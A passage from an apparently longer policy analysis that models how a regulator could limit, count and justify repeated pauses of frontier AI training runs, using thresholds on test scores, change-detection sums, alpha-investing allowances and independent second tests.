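| Developer | Second | Third | The developer uses up the count on cheap runs |
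| Developer and hazard | First | Second | Officials describe the same danger in a new way |
| Requesting state | Second | First | Allied countries take turns |

Counting pauses by developer is the most dangerous choice. A developer could train a small model that was likely to fail a test but easy to clear afterwards, and accept two short pauses. The regulator would then need much stronger evidence to stop a more important run. Counting by run avoids this, but gives a developer with 20 runs a year little protection against repeated pauses.

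Each limit should probably apply to something different. A cap on renewals should apply to the run, because it is meant to limit how long the regulator can stop that run. A cooling-off period meant to prevent harassment should apply to the requesting state and its evidence. A rising standard of proof makes most sense for repeated suspicions of the same hazard in the same run, because investigators have already looked for that hazard and not found it.

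### How much danger a rising standard would miss

A rising standard of proof lets the regulator order a first pause on weak evidence but requires stronger evidence for each later one. To see the drawback, suppose the evidence must be strong enough that the regulator finds a real danger in 27% of first pauses, 50% of second pauses and 80% of third pauses.

The calculation needs an assumption about test scores. Let the scores of safe runs follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The original test flags 5% of safe runs, so its threshold is 1.645. It catches 90% of dangerous runs, so if their scores have the same spread, their average must be 1.282 above the threshold, at about 2.926. For any threshold *t*, the share of safe runs flagged and the share of dangerous runs caught are

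*f* = 1 − Φ(*t*) and *h* = 1 − Φ(*t* − 2.926)

where Φ(*t*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *t*. With 2 dangerous runs and 98 safe ones, the confirmation rate is 2*h* / (2*h* + 98*f*). It equals 50% when 2*h* = 98*f*, and 80% when 2*h* is four times 98*f*. Solving for *t* gives the following results if the regulator applies each standard to all 100 runs:

| Share of pauses confirmed | Threshold | Dangerous runs caught | False alarms a year | Misses a year | Chance that a run exactly at the threshold is dangerous |
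|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27% | 1.645 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.2 | 3% |
| 50% | 2.145 | 78% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 13% |
| 80% | 2.760 | 57% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 48% |

The middle threshold catches 1.57 dangerous runs a year and wrongly flags 1.57 safe ones. The highest threshold catches 1.13 and wrongly flags 0.28, so 80% of its 1.41 pauses a year stop dangerous runs.

Moderate alarm fatigue could justify raising the standard of proof from 27% to 50%, but raising it from 50% to 80% would require a much stronger effect. The first increase avoids about 14 false alarms for each additional miss, while the second avoids only three. If a disaster does 100 times as much harm as a pause and everyone complies, the 27%, 50% and 80% standards have yearly net benefits of about 173, 153 and 112 times the harm of one pause. The 50% standard is therefore better than the 27% one if the extra false alarms under the 27% standard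 would reduce people's response by more than about 11%. The 80% standard is better than the 50% one only if the extra false alarms under the 50% standard would reduce it by more than about 27%.

The effect of a standard of proof also depends on whether the law applies it to each pause or to the average pause. The table's standards apply to the average, and many pauses rest on weaker evidence than that. If the law required each pause to have at least an 80% chance of being right, the threshold would rise to about 3.27 and the test would catch only 37% of dangerous runs. Requiring each pause to be more likely right than wrong would have about the same effect as requiring an 80% average.

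In the three-flag example, Model B has already failed the ordinary test, which is enough to stop it if the regulator counts by run. If the regulator counts by developer and hazard, the 50% standard applies, and a dangerous model that has failed the ordinary test has about an 87% chance of also meeting it. If the regulator counts by developer, the 80% standard applies, and the chance falls to 63%.

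Real scores may not follow bell curves, and assuming they do may overstate how well strict standards work. Under that assumption, a test that wrongly flags 1% of safe runs would catch 73% of dangerous ones, compared with 60% for the stricter test in the original example.

### Adding up weak evidence

A rising standard of proof makes each new warning harder to act on. Methods from change detection, a branch of statistics central to factory quality control, often make later warnings easier to act on, because several weak warnings together can be strong evidence that something has changed.

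The statistician E. S. Page introduced the best-known method in 1954. After each test, the regulator would add the new score to a running total and subtract a fixed amount *k*. If the total fell below zero, it would go back to zero. The alarm would sound when the total exceeded a limit *H*. In symbols, the total after test *n* is

*C*<sub>*n*</sub> = max(0, *C*<sub>*n*−1</sub> + *x*<sub>*n*</sub> − *k*)

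where *x*<sub>*n*</sub> is the latest score. The best *k* is half the size of the change that the regulator wants to detect. Harmless scores usually pull the total back towards zero, while a lasting increase pushes it up. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives an example with 20 groups of measurements whose average rises slightly after the tenth. No single group looks abnormal, but the running total crosses its limit at the thirteenth.

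A higher limit makes false alarms much rarer but delays detection modestly. In Bourazas's tables for a change of one standard deviation, raising *H* from 2.849 to 5.071 reduces false alarms from one per 100 tests to one per 1,000. By the formula in the same lecture, the average time to detect a real change rises from about 6.1 tests to 10.5.

This happens because the delay grows with the logarithm of the time between false alarms. *Quickest Change Detection with Leave-one-out Density Estimation* (2022) gives the minimum worst-case delay as approximately |log *α*|/*D*, where *α* is the false-alarm rate and *D* measures how much the scores change. For a change of one standard deviation, *D* is 1/2, so each tenfold cut in false alarms adds about 4.6 tests to the delay. The theory comes from *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution* (Lorden, 1971), which showed that Page's method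 comes close to this minimum when false alarms are rare. Moustakides later proved the method exactly optimal by the same criterion.

A delay of 4.4 tests is less than five days if the developer tests its model daily but about a month if it tests weekly, and Model B had only 15 days of training left. Testing more often can shorten the delay, but a model changes little from one day to the next, so an error in Monday's score is likely to recur on Tuesday. In Bourazas's example, a correlation of 0.5 between successive scores cuts the average time between false alarms from 200 tests to 38. The usual remedy is to predict each score from earlier ones and add up only the prediction errors, which requires a good record of normal, safe runs.

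Page's method treats past suspicion more sensibly than a simple count of pauses. Once investigators had cleared Model A of the pathogen danger, the regulator would reset Model A's total for that danger to zero. Model B would start with its own total. If a pause ended without a finding, the total would stay where it was, so a little more evidence could justify another pause. A rising standard that counted unconfirmed pauses would instead make the next pause harder to order.

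### An allowance for mistakes

Researchers who test thousands of hypotheses also produce false alarms, which they call false discoveries. In *Alpha-Investing*, Foster and Stine (2008) proposed giving the researcher an allowance for error. A test that finds nothing uses up part of the allowance, and a discovery adds to it.

In *Generalized Alpha Investing* (2013), a test with a false-positive rate of *a* reduces the allowance by *a*/(1 − *a*) if it finds nothing. If the allowance starts at 0.05 and each test has a false-positive rate of 2%, about 0.009 remains after two tests that find nothing, so the next test can have a false-positive rate of at most 0.9%. With the bell curves used above, that test would catch about 71% of dangerous runs, compared with 81% for the 2% test. A discovery would add as much as 0.05 to the allowance and let the researcher return to the 2% test. Alpha-investing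 therefore works like a rising standard of proof that can fall again after a discovery.

A regulator could adapt Foster and Stine's method by treating each pause as a test and each confirmed danger as a discovery. False alarms would then use up the allowance, and confirmed dangers would restore it. But the guarantee would limit only how often investigators confirmed a danger that did not exist, not how often the regulator paused a safe run. It also applies to the ratio of expected false discoveries to expected discoveries. *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance* (2016) warns that this ratio can differ greatly from the expected share of discoveries that are false when results vary a lot. With only six or seven pauses a year, they would.

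A simpler version would deduct one unit from the regulator's allowance for each false alarm and return some units for each confirmed pause. In the 100-run example, the regulator has 4.9 false alarms and 1.8 confirmed pauses a year, so each confirmation would have to return about 2.7 units to keep the allowance steady. If each returned only one unit, half of all pauses would have to be right. Lawmakers would in effect choose the acceptable confirmation rate when they set the return. They would also have to decide how many units to deduct for an unconfirmed pause. If they deducted none, the regulator would have a reason to leave weak suspicions unresolved.

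Even a good regulator could run out of pauses through bad luck. There is about a one-in-five chance that its first five pauses will all be false alarms, and with a starting allowance of five units it could then order no more. In the three-flag example, an allowance of two would run out before anyone tested Model B. *Online control of the false discovery rate with decaying memory* (Ramdas, Yang and colleagues, 2017) calls running out this way "alpha-death". *Online false discovery rate control for anomaly detection in time series* (2021) describes it as the biggest practical problem in applying such methods to anomaly detection.

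The opposite problem is "piggybacking". A researcher who makes many early discoveries builds up a large allowance and can then make a string of errors. A regulator with several confirmed pauses could likewise use its allowance to impose pauses based on weak evidence.

Ramdas and colleagues suggest giving results less weight as they age. A researcher with almost no allowance left could also stop testing for a while and start again, or reset the allowance every year. In one of their simulations, where only 1% of hypotheses described a real effect, the procedure ran out of allowance and made no more discoveries, while a version that stopped and restarted could make new ones.

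Fading is the safest of these remedies for pauses. A regulator that stopped ordering pauses for a while would create the same gap as a cooling-off period, and a yearly reset would encourage developers to start their riskiest runs late in a year when the regulator had used up its allowance. If the weight of a false alarm instead halved every three months, the two false alarms over Model A would count as about 0.9 by 1 August, so an allowance of two would let the regulator pause Model B.

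### Why an earlier all-clear says little about the next model

The main objection to limiting pauses is that AI models keep becoming more capable. Two false alarms are a good reason to doubt the test, but they give little reason to think the next model is safe. Investigators were right to clear Model A of the pathogen danger in February, but Model B was dangerous in August because it was more capable.

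Suppose that as models improve, the number of dangerous runs rises from 2 in 100 to 10 in 100. If the law fixes the highest threshold as a test score of 2.760, about 96% of pauses will be right, so the regulator will look very accurate, but the number of dangerous runs it misses will rise from 0.9 to 4.3 a year. If the law instead requires 80% of pauses to be right, the regulator can lower the threshold to about 2.0 and catch 82% of dangerous runs. A standard based on probability is therefore better than a fixed score, but the regulator would have to persuade people that dangerous runs had become more common before an accident proved it.

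A supporter of limits could reply that safety methods also improve, so more capable models need not be more dangerous. The count could also restart with each substantially more capable model, which would have let the regulator stop Model B. But nearly every leading developer's next model would restart the count, so the limit would mostly prevent repeated pauses on the same model. That would disappoint developers who want protection from a long series of pauses.

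Growing computing power also makes a fixed waiting period riskier. In Gan's model, a leading country and a follower both pause while their stock of chips doubles every six months. If the follower secretly resumes work at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch the leader. If it resumes after a year, it needs only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, even though the gap between their models has not changed. The leader has to discover the cheating and respond within that time. A rule that made it wait 180 days would use up about half of that time at the start of the pause, but more than all of it after two years.

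In Gan's model, even a short delay in restarting work shortens the period in which cooperation is worthwhile. A shorter response time requires more intensive monitoring, which eventually costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. In the main example, cooperation remains worthwhile until month 18.9. If the leader needs one month to restart its work after discovering cheating, cooperation remains worthwhile only until month 14.8, and if it needs two months, until month 10.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8, and a verified commitment to equal safety research extends it to month 25.5.

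These dates depend on illustrative inputs. If computing power doubled every three months, for example, cooperation would last only until month 10.9. Gan models one long pause by two countries, without repeated renewals or false findings of cheating. Gan thinks false findings could make an agreement harder to sustain, while repeated renewals could make it easier, because countries that expect to keep cooperating have more to lose by cheating.

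The same growth would let a developer do more training during a cooling-off period. If training speed rises in proportion to computing power, and computing power doubles every six months, a developer could complete nearly three runs in 180 days instead of two. A year later, it could complete 11 or 12 runs of the original size in 180 days. Gan suggests that a long agreement might need a detection standard that tightens over time. A regulator could similarly shorten the cooling-off period each year, or end it once the developer had used a set amount of computation.

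### Publishing the record and checking each alarm

A regulator worried about its credibility could publish its confirmation rate instead of ordering fewer pauses. This would cause no extra misses, and it would add to the benefit of stating the probability behind each pause. But the published rate would be imprecise for years. After three years and 20 pauses, a regulator with a true rate of 27% could easily show a confirmation rate anywhere between 10% and 45%. Even so, the published rate would help people recognise a useless test, because a test that flagged runs at random would have only about a 6% chance of two or more confirmations in 20 pauses.

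Publication would not give the developer back any lost time, and a rival that only wanted delay would not care about the regulator's reputation. Independent assessors could help with both problems. An assessor could run a second test of the same quality within three days, and the regulator would continue the pause only if the model failed again. If the two tests make independent errors, only about 0.2 safe runs a year would fail both, while 81% of dangerous runs would. The 80% standard of proof would cause about as many false alarms but catch only 57% of dangerous runs.

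The regulator would still order 6.7 pauses a year, but most would end after three days. If the rest lasted 30 days, developers would lose about 70 days a year in total instead of about 200.

The second test has to be independent. If the assessor used similar questions and reproduced the first result half the time, about 2.6 safe runs a year would fail both tests, and only 40% of the longer pauses would be correct. An assessor chosen and paid by the developer might also be too willing to clear its models.

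In the three-flag example, an independent assessor would have a 95% chance of ending each of Model A's pauses within three days, instead of 20 and 50 days. It would also have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing Model B.
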